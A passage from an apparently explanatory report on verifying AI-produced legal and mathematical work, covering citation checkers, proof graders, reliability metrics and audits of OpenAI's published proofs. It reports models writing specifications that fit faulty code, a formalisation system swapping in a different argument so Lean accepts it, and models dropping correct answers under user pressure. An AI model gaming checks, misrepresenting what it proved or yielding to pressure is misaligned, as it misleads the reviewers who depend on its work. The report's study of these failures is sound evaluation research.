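| It is in order and has each value as many times as the input | None; only [1, 2, 2] passes |

The third specification lets the routine replace one of the 2s with a second 1, even though it sounds complete. If the list held payments, the total would be wrong but the proof would still be valid. Mistranslated theorems cause the same problem in mathematics.

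A specification can also be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a program that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The specification requires only that a small letter become some capital, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. It also excludes "+" and "~" as inputs, although the program handles both correctly. A verifier accepted the program under this specification.

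*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) measured how often models write specifications that don't match the requirement when the program is faulty. A sound specification should make the verifier reject such a program. The models wrote a specification that was both syntactically correct and consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs.

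The most dangerous outcome, in which the verifier accepts the faulty program, was much rarer. In two parts of the study, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 63 specifications that led to this outcome. Of these, 25 were too weak, and in the other 38 the model had based the specification on the faulty code instead of the requirement. These results are a good reason to write the specification from the requirement before showing the model any code.

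### Reliability across repeated runs

Each of these tests can also show whether a system succeeds consistently. In the analog benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 18 all three times. Claude Fable 5 solved 45 at least once and 32 all three times.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 68% | 78% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 48 | 45 |
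| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 18 | 32 |
| All three, if every attempt had the same chance | 15.7 | 23.7 |
| Consistency, from the (2p − 1)² formula | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The fourth row is the average pass rate cubed, times 50 tasks. Sol's result is close to this figure, so its failures were spread almost as if every attempt at every task had a 68% chance of success. Fable's failures were concentrated on certain tasks. The last row uses the consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues from the first section. Three attempts per task give only a rough estimate.

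Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency with two other measures into an overall reliability score. Their consistency measure also covers whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% with reworded instructions scores 0.75. The researchers also tested agents with failing tools and altered data formats.

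The predictability score compares the agent's stated confidence, c, with the outcome, y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 on a task it completes and 0.19 on one it fails. An agent that states 70% confidence before every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help predict which tasks will fail.

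Overall reliability rose less than accuracy, as the first section noted. It improved moderately on simulated customer service but hardly at all on open-ended assistance. Consistency stayed low, and the other two measures improved only in part:

- Robustness to failing tools and changed formats was already near its maximum for most models. Robustness to reworded instructions still varied widely, with modest gains in the latest models.
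- Calibration improved noticeably, but on open-ended tasks the models became no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some recent ones became worse.

A sufficiently accurate system would also be reliable, since a system that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from that accurate. Their overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster, such as a deleted database.

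### Engineering that someone signs off

The engineering scores above come from digital models and don't show how many mistakes a licensed engineer would catch before approving a design, or how the finished product would perform. The CAD tasks covered only single parts and didn't check whether a workshop could make them. The analog benchmark stopped before layout, when designers arrange a circuit's physical shapes on the chip. The building study's earthquake and wind simulations assumed the structure would spring back undamaged and tested one direction at a time.

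Other benchmarks cover more subjects but also rely on simulation. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) has 50 design briefs, some from aerospace and steel construction standards, and checks the parts by simulating stress, vibration and buckling. *SimuVerity* (2026) covers 101 simulation models in ten engineering fields.

In a conventional workshop, inspection would catch many of the CAD errors. Rodrigues and colleagues note that a ring of bolt holes in the wrong place would fail the inspection of the first part, and that a hole that stops short would show up at assembly. By then the firm has already wasted material and time. Some manufacturers use the digital model as the specification, so a part that reproduces an error in the model passes inspection.

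## Experiments on detecting the errors

Researchers have tested AI checkers, and sometimes people, on briefs and proofs that contain known errors.

A checker can miss a real error or flag something correct. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Neither measure is enough alone, because a checker that flags every line has perfect recall but doesn't show which lines are wrong, and one that flags only a single obvious mistake has perfect precision but misses all the others.

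### AI citation checkers

For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues at Princeton sorted the citation errors that courts had described into five types. They planted these errors in excerpts from federal appellate briefs written before lawyers used language models.

| Type of error | How the researchers planted it | Share found by GPT-5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Cited a series of law reports that does not exist | Over 80% |
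| Mismatched name | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the right case | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misrepresentation | Altered what the brief said the court had held | 83.2% |

The dataset has 1,300 entries. Of these, 1,000 are brief excerpts, half of which contain planted errors. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for the study by Dahl and colleagues, and 42 of these are correct.

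For each excerpt, the agent could take up to 30 steps, such as searching a database, opening an opinion or looking for a quoted phrase. It tracked which citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average and found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without tools.

Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 55.0%. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

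Solving for precision gives

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

This matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report, and means that about three in five of the agent's flags are false alarms. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 had higher precision (76.1%) but lower recall (62.8%). The table shows what each would mean for a clerk if the filings contained 100 real errors and each flag took ten minutes (an invented figure) to check.

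| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors found | 84 | 63 |
| Real errors missed | 16 | 37 |
| False flags | 122 | 20 |
| Clerk's time | 34 hours | 14 hours |

Precision also depends on how common errors are, so a checker that performs well on a test with many errors can waste a lot of time on briefs with few. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contain an error. If the test excerpts had the same mix, GPT-5 raised about 40 false flags for every 100 sound citations, and Claude Code about 6. At the same rates, in a set of briefs with 1,000 citations, 20 of them wrong, GPT-5 would find 17 of the errors and raise about 390 false flags, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. Claude Code would find 13 errors and raise about 63 false flags, so 17% of its flags would be correct.

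Many of the mistakes had little to do with legal reasoning. Liu and colleagues examined the non-existent cases, mismatched names and misquotations that GPT-5 missed. In 36.7% of these misses, the agent ran out of steps, often after repeating a search that had already failed. In another 30.6%, it stopped before checking every citation, overlooked some of the text or returned its answer in the wrong format. Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

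Some of the planted errors, such as a reference to a series of law reports that doesn't exist, were also easier to detect than real ones. An AI system that invents a case usually gives it a plausible reference.

### Does the opinion support the claim?

A narrower test gives the checker the whole court opinion, so a wrong answer can't be due to a failed search. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used decisions of New York's highest court to build 3,396 short claims like those lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A quarter of the claims are supported by the cited opinion, half contradict it, and the remaining quarter contain something absent from it. Seven models read each opinion and classified the claims.

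| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims marked "supported" | Unmentioned claims marked "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, because a model needs only one conflicting sentence to find a contradiction but has to check the whole opinion to establish that something is missing. Models averaged 72% accuracy, their lowest, when the claim mentioned a relevant precedent that the opinion never cited, and 97% when the claim changed a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". They also sometimes missed that a claim attributed the majority's holding to a dissenting judge.

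All seven models were wrong together on only eight claims, so a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes. But part of the measured error depends on a strict definition of "unsupported". One opinion said that a defendant had violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The statute does cover that offence, and many lawyers would accept the claim, but the answer key marks it as unsupported because the opinion doesn't use those words.

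Gemini's high score may also be flattering. The same model had extracted the genuine examples on which the researchers based the artificial claims.

### AI graders of proofs

A system that writes good proofs may still be poor at judging them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

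Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted errors into correct solutions that should lower the grade by a certain number of marks out of seven. They measured agreement with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The score weights each disagreement by its square, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

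Two experts' grades agreed with each other at 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70 agreement with the experts' grades, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these, the best model reached only 0.53. This second test is closer to research, where nobody has a correct solution to compare against.

Several models also graded too generously. Even when given the correct solution, Gemini 3 Pro Preview awarded about 1.4 marks too many on average, and Kimi K2.5 awarded more than 2 too many.

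Barkallah and colleagues used the First Proof referees' reports to test graders on research mathematics. They left out the error-ridden Momus proofs and kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. Three were essentially flawless, and the other 13 contained 24 distinct errors. A grader had to quote each faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it.

GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof as a whole, with a precision of 76%. Barkallah and colleagues then had it rewrite each proof as a set of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check the modules separately. This way it found 66% of the errors, with a precision of 77%. The sample contained 24 errors, so the new method found only about three more, which is weak evidence that it is better. It still missed about eight. The sample also omits the proofs on which referees disagreed, which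 are probably harder to grade.

An error that the method caught in a competition proof shows why modules can help. A lemma showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but a later step used it as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof, the lemma and the step that uses it are pages apart, and the module puts them next to each other.

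Errors were harder to detect in longer texts. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, and it flagged several other places per paper. Some of those flags may be real errors that the authors never disclosed, so nobody knows the true precision.

### Checking one proposed error

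Checking a proposed error is a smaller task than judging a whole proof. To judge a whole proof, a checker has to search every step for errors, and if it finds none, the proof may be correct or the checker may have missed one. If someone claims that Step 4 uses a stronger form of Lemma 2 than the proof established, the checker only has to compare the two forms and decide whether the difference matters.

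Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a checker around this difference. It works as follows:

- A model splits the solution in two, then splits each part again, and looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in every part.
- For each possible error, the model makes 16 independent checks, each time deciding whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
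- The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error received. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

They tested it on 94 solutions (59 invalid, 35 valid) to the 20 problems in the first two First Proof batches. They used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, they measured how well its scores separated serious errors from the rest, using the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. That chance was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for individual proposed errors, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

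The threshold has to be strict, because each suspected error adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof. Suppose a model proposes ten errors in a valid solution and has a 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one. If these mistakes are independent, it will reject the solution with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Nie and colleagues allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions and compared how many invalid ones it caught. Taking 16 votes on the whole solution caught 35.9%, and taking 64 votes caught no more, as expected if a model misses the same error each time. Checking proposed errors caught 58.0%, and training the model that did these checks raised the figure to 62.3%.

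These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used in the test. In a separate test on university competition problems, they set the threshold beforehand, using other valid solutions. The checker rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones, so its advantage does not depend entirely on choosing the threshold on the test solutions.

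Ospanov and colleagues used a similar idea for grading. They had a model write a justification for each mark from 0 to 7, then judge which justification was fairest. Agreement with the experts rose from about 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview but barely changed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't yet grade a proof of an open problem.

### A checker that could only say no

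A checker can stop working without anyone noticing. The agents in *Viva La Vida* tried to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes. Whenever an agent claimed a solution, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the argument, and the system would accept it only if all three approved.

The crash that the harness stored as a rejection was one of many. The agents submitted twelve claimed solutions, and the Claude reviewer failed on ten of them. Eight times it returned an answer that the software could not read, and twice there was a connection or service error. The harness recorded all ten as "not approved", so the system could not have accepted any of them, however good. The runs finished normally, without warning the operator.

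Counting a missing verdict as a rejection prevents a software fault from letting an unchecked proof through, and requiring unanimity protects against one careless reviewer. Together, these rules produced a checker that rejected everything. It would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false proofs, but testing it on a proof known to be correct would reveal the fault. *Viva La Vida* suggests recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alerting the operator.

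Disagreement between the models was still useful. Gemini approved three arguments that were each meant to settle the problem, and GPT rejected all three. A system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution three times. No expert judged these arguments, so GPT's rejections do not prove that the arguments were wrong.

The reviews also created a new source of error. The system saved useful results in a library for later agents, and 24 of the 93 results it added came from reviews of rejected arguments. One entry read: "Balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The reviewer had written this to correct somebody's arithmetic, but the library presented it as an established fact about the problem. Of the 1,469 answers that agents received from the library, 174 cited at least one result from these reviews. The study didn't measure whether any of them led to a propagated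 error.

### People as checkers

Most of these experiments use experts' judgements as the answer key, but experts also accept wrong proofs. Hard2Verify is a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. PhD-level mathematicians marked every step as right or wrong and passed 42 solutions in full. Nie and colleagues re-examined these 42 and found five invalid, including one that relied on a theorem that does not exist. Another expert confirmed that all five were invalid.

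Another of the five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The rest of the solution depended on the reasonable-sounding but false claim that every cut must run all the way across. If a square is cut into a top half and a bottom half, and only the bottom half is then cut vertically in two, the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, at a point that is a corner of just two rectangles.

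Five out of 42 is not a general error rate for mathematicians, but these reviewers were specialists asked to check each step. Experts also differ on how much an error matters. The two graders in the study by Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark of each other on 85%.

A reviewer who has doubts may ask the model whether it is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which this question changed 4–11% of answers, though it gave the model no new information. Objecting can do more damage. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues of medical and mathematical questions, in which models went from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A mistaken reviewer can thus cause a model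 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and then take its agreement as confirmation. It is safer to ask for something the reviewer can inspect, such as the relevant passage in a court opinion or line of a proof.

One explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and raters tend to reward agreement. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* favours this explanation, but it remains an inference because the researchers couldn't look inside the models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* provides some evidence that people prefer agreement, reporting that participants who discussed personal conflicts with agreeable models trusted them more and rated them as less biased.

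If people trust agreeable answers more, training a model for approval might also make its wrong answers harder to spot. Evidence that models change their answers under pressure doesn't establish this. To test it directly, researchers could give reviewers work from the same model before and after such training, allow the same time for each, and compare how many wrong answers they accept. The result could differ between a legal memo and a proof, because a convincing tone may matter less when the reader has to follow every step.

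### What checking costs

In the test by Liu and colleagues, the excerpts contained about 3.5 citations on average, so GPT-5 used roughly 4.4 steps per citation. At that rate, the longest brief they collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take about 4,400 steps. This estimate may be too low, since the agent reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts. Liu and colleagues also report that commercial legal databases charge up to $100 per query.

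Nie and colleagues estimate that their method used about 187,000 tokens per solution for competition proofs, nearly half of them to check the proposed errors. The three runs in *Viva La Vida* cost $5,694 and took 186 hours in total, including both the proof search and the checking.

Expert time is harder to buy. Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for grading legal answers works out at 30 to 60 minutes per question. In mathematics, an expert still has to read every proof that an AI checker lets through. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of proofs an expert reads for each valid one found:

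1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

Here p is the share of all proofs that are valid, c is the share of invalid proofs that the checker rejects, and f is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. The table applies the formula to the First Proof results with gpt-oss-120b, assuming that one proof in ten is valid and that each checker rejects 5% of valid proofs.

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one found |
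|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.0 |
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 35.9% | 7.1 |
| Checks of proposed errors | 58.0% | 5.0 |
| Checks of proposed errors, after training | 62.3% | 4.6 |

Even a weak checker could therefore halve the amount experts have to read. It would also discard one valid proof in twenty. That loss is small when there are many valid proofs to choose from, but serious when a single one would settle an open problem.

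## Audits of published AI mathematics

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. These problems are among the many questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site only means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research he had missed. Weil's post has since disappeared, and the OpenAI researchers admitted their mistake.

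Checking the proofs line by line would not have revealed this error, because other people had written them and they may all have been correct. An audit of AI mathematics therefore has to check whether a result is new as well as whether it is correct.

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing proofs that its models had produced themselves. In August it released ten results on long-standing open problems. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*, the manuscripts ran to 249 pages and came with Lean proofs that had no unproven steps. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that a spokesperson took responsibility for the correctness of the results but said the company would make small updates to the paper that week.

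### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of reasoning.

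Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which is not a success rate because OpenAI left out results that it considered minor and a family may answer more than one problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds of problem the model usually gets wrong.

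About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to a figure from the repository reported by the Argentine news site Infobae. If the same share applies to the 372 families, about 216 of them have only a prose proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reports. It also revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, others only clarified hypotheses or dependencies, and one updated an obsolete citation.

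Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts and cites Scientific American.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This figure covers only what people found in about a day and includes changes that did not correct an error, so it doesn't show how many of the manuscripts are wrong. A later report by Infobae still gives three withdrawals. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors to find. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

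Experts who have read some of the manuscripts give mixed accounts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae (2026). Even if he meant one of the seven, the share is well below 42%, so formalisation may be very uneven between fields. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he read cited other people's work better.

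Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague found a manuscript on one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a referee (24 Канал, *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, 2026). Lee also showed one of the prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled it a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, because AI graders often misjudge proofs. The colleague's complaint is a bigger problem for an audit, because specialists who can't follow a proof can't find its errors.

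### How one error reached three papers

The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, which in turn invalidated a construction that two other manuscripts used. A construction is an explicit method for building an object with a required property, such as a network in which every route is long.

An invented example shows how such an error spreads. Paper A describes an object and calculates its score as 5 + 3 = 8, which is above the required 6. The plus should be a minus, so the score is 2 and the object does not qualify. Paper B uses the object to refute a conjecture, and Paper C uses it to show that an algorithm is slow. Every step that B and C add may be valid, but both papers depend on a qualifying object that nobody has built. Someone checking B will find the mistake only if they follow its citation back to A.

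The theorems in all three papers may still be true. If someone finds another object with a score above 6, the arguments in B and C will work again without changes.

Counting withdrawn papers is also a poor way to count mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one error, and an error in a more widely used lemma could have affected many more. The 372 families contain almost two manuscripts each on average, so many manuscripts may depend on shared results.

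Errors in published AI mathematics can also affect other researchers' work. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026), an October paper on quantum games, cites both a chapter of OpenAI's August collection and a later OpenAI manuscript. To tell whether the paper's own theorem depends on either, a reader has to check how the proof uses them, because a paper can cite a result without relying on it. OpenAI plans to describe the dependencies between proofs better in future releases, which would make it easier to find every paper that an error affects.

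### What a Lean check covers

Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Lean would catch a sign error in a formal proof, because the next step would no longer follow. But several things can still go wrong even when Lean works correctly.

| Problem | Invented example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra axiom | The file assumes the hardest lemma as an axiom | Have Lean list the axioms the theorem uses |
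| Unfinished lemma | The main theorem relies on a lemma whose proof is the word "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof | The same list shows it |
| Mistranslated statement | The paper's theorem covers all integers, but the formal one covers only even integers | Read the formal theorem and its definitions |
| Different argument | The formal proof reaches the right theorem by another route | Compare the paper and the Lean code step by step |

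A program can detect the first two problems in seconds. Detecting the third takes a mathematician, who only has to check the theorem and the definitions behind it, so the work may be manageable even if the proof is enormous. The fourth matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its lemmas, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Finding it can mean comparing hundreds of pages with a huge body of code.

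### A wrong proof with a correct translation

The fourth problem is the subject of *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026). Their first example is the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

GPT-6 Astra was given a deliberately wrong proof of the theorem that the polynomial p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) equals 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

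They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that Lean would accept. It used the correct factorisation instead:

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

The square is never negative, and x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. Lean accepted the proof, and a user who saw only that could easily conclude that the original argument was right.

In a second example, the original proof was correct, but the model still replaced it with a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues attribute both results to how such systems work. The system starts with a formal theorem and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. No step compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by changing the argument.

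Translating the Lean code back into English would still require someone to check that the translation matches the code, then compare it with the original argument.

### Four derivatives or five

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof concludes that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the flow breaks down as some quantity grows without limit. The model worked for about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the result took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

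The company published a written paper and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they did not match.

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation

Nφ = F

on a square whose opposite edges are joined. F is a known smooth function with an average of zero, and N takes the derivative in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma limits the size of the solution φ and its derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F.

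Both versions break F into waves. Each wave has a frequency (a, b), where a and b are whole numbers, with size k = √(a² + b²). Apart from a constant factor, applying N multiplies the wave by (√2 − 1)a + b, so finding φ means dividing by this number. It is never zero for a nonzero frequency, because √2 is irrational, but it can be small, such as about −0.03 for the frequency (12, −5). At worst, the division enlarges a wave by a constant times k.

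Suppose the lemma has to control m derivatives of φ, using m + s derivatives of F. Ignoring constants, the contribution from a wave of frequency size k is then at most

kᵐ × k × 1/kᵐ⁺ˢ = 1/kˢ⁻¹

The first factor comes from taking m derivatives of φ and the second from dividing by the small number. The third comes from the smoothness of F, since the amplitudes of the waves in a smoother function fall faster as their frequency rises.

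The contributions from all the waves must have a finite sum. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about k grows in proportion to k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/kˢ⁻² over k = 1, 2, 3, ….

| Extra derivatives of F (s) | Limit on each wave | Total behaves like the sum of | Finite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/k² | 1/k | No |
| 4, as in the written paper | 1/k³ | 1/k² | Yes |
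| 5, as in the Lean version | 1/k⁴ | 1/k³ | Yes |

Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, and the written lemma uses four. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five. In the following estimates, ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r, while C and K are constants that can depend on m:

written paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean version: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean estimate is weaker because its right-hand side can be much larger. For a wave that oscillates 100 times across the square, each additional derivative multiplies the maximum by 2π × 100, or about 628. Bastounis and colleagues found the same difference of one derivative in several other parts of the Lean code.

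The calculation above supports the written estimate, so this mismatch is no reason to think the lemma is false. But Lean has not checked that estimate, so a mathematician using the four-derivative version elsewhere can't cite the Lean proof for it.

A second mismatch is larger. To help prove that two solutions of a constructed problem have the same velocity, the paper bounds the effect of the difference in pressure between them. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference in velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space, and its proof uses a substantially different method. Another estimate in the paper bounds the first measure in terms of this spatial variation, but deriving the paper's bound from the Lean one would require bounding the spatial variation in terms of the first measure.

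When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. The team then had to check both versions by hand. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the discrepancy emerged only after two weeks of detailed checking. The team examined two passages closely, so their work does not show how much of the paper differs from the code.

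Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen said he thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though not the one in the paper. Deutschlandfunk Nova reported that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch between the code and the paper. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

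If so, the written proof remains unverified despite the Lean proof, and experts still have to read its 166 pages. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, several experts reading it told Scientific American that the argument does not seem to follow the earlier Spanish work it first appeared to build on. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had not fully understood the proof when publishing it.

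The theorem is also narrower than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's proof adds an external force to the fluid, which the official wording of the prize problem permits. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down in the same way without an external force, a question that attracts more interest.

### Can any program translate mathematics faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one of them, p. The book defines n as the smallest natural number for which

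p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is elementary if r exists, but r exists only if there is an n for which the equation has no solution. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so r does not exist in this case. A faithful translator should therefore refuse to translate the remark, but a careless one could use Lean's function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 if the set is empty. The code would then set n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the remark as a true statement about a number that the textbook never defined.

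If the polynomials have nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can decide in every case whether r exists. The proof builds on work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has whole-number solutions.

The translator's task is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Even a hypothetical device that could solve the halting problem would not be enough. For any single n, one could write a program that searches for a solution and use the device to check whether the search will ever stop. If it never stops, n has no solution and so meets the definition. But if every n has a solution, one would have to keep checking larger values of n forever. Bastounis and colleagues extend the result to still harder problems, with no upper limit, and summarise it as a proof that faithful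 translation is "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem rules out a program that is right about every possible text. It doesn't give an error rate for ordinary papers, where mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it. A translator could also require that proof or stop. A simpler explanation for the Navier–Stokes mismatches is that the system's output had to pass Lean's checks but did not have to follow the paper.

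In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at a book on algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had succeeded only with material already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

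The critics chose what to examine, so their complaints do not measure the error rate across all 26 books. But if a mistranslated theorem enters a shared library, Lean will correctly check every later proof against the wrong statement.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework behind the accepted descriptions of three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem on it is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

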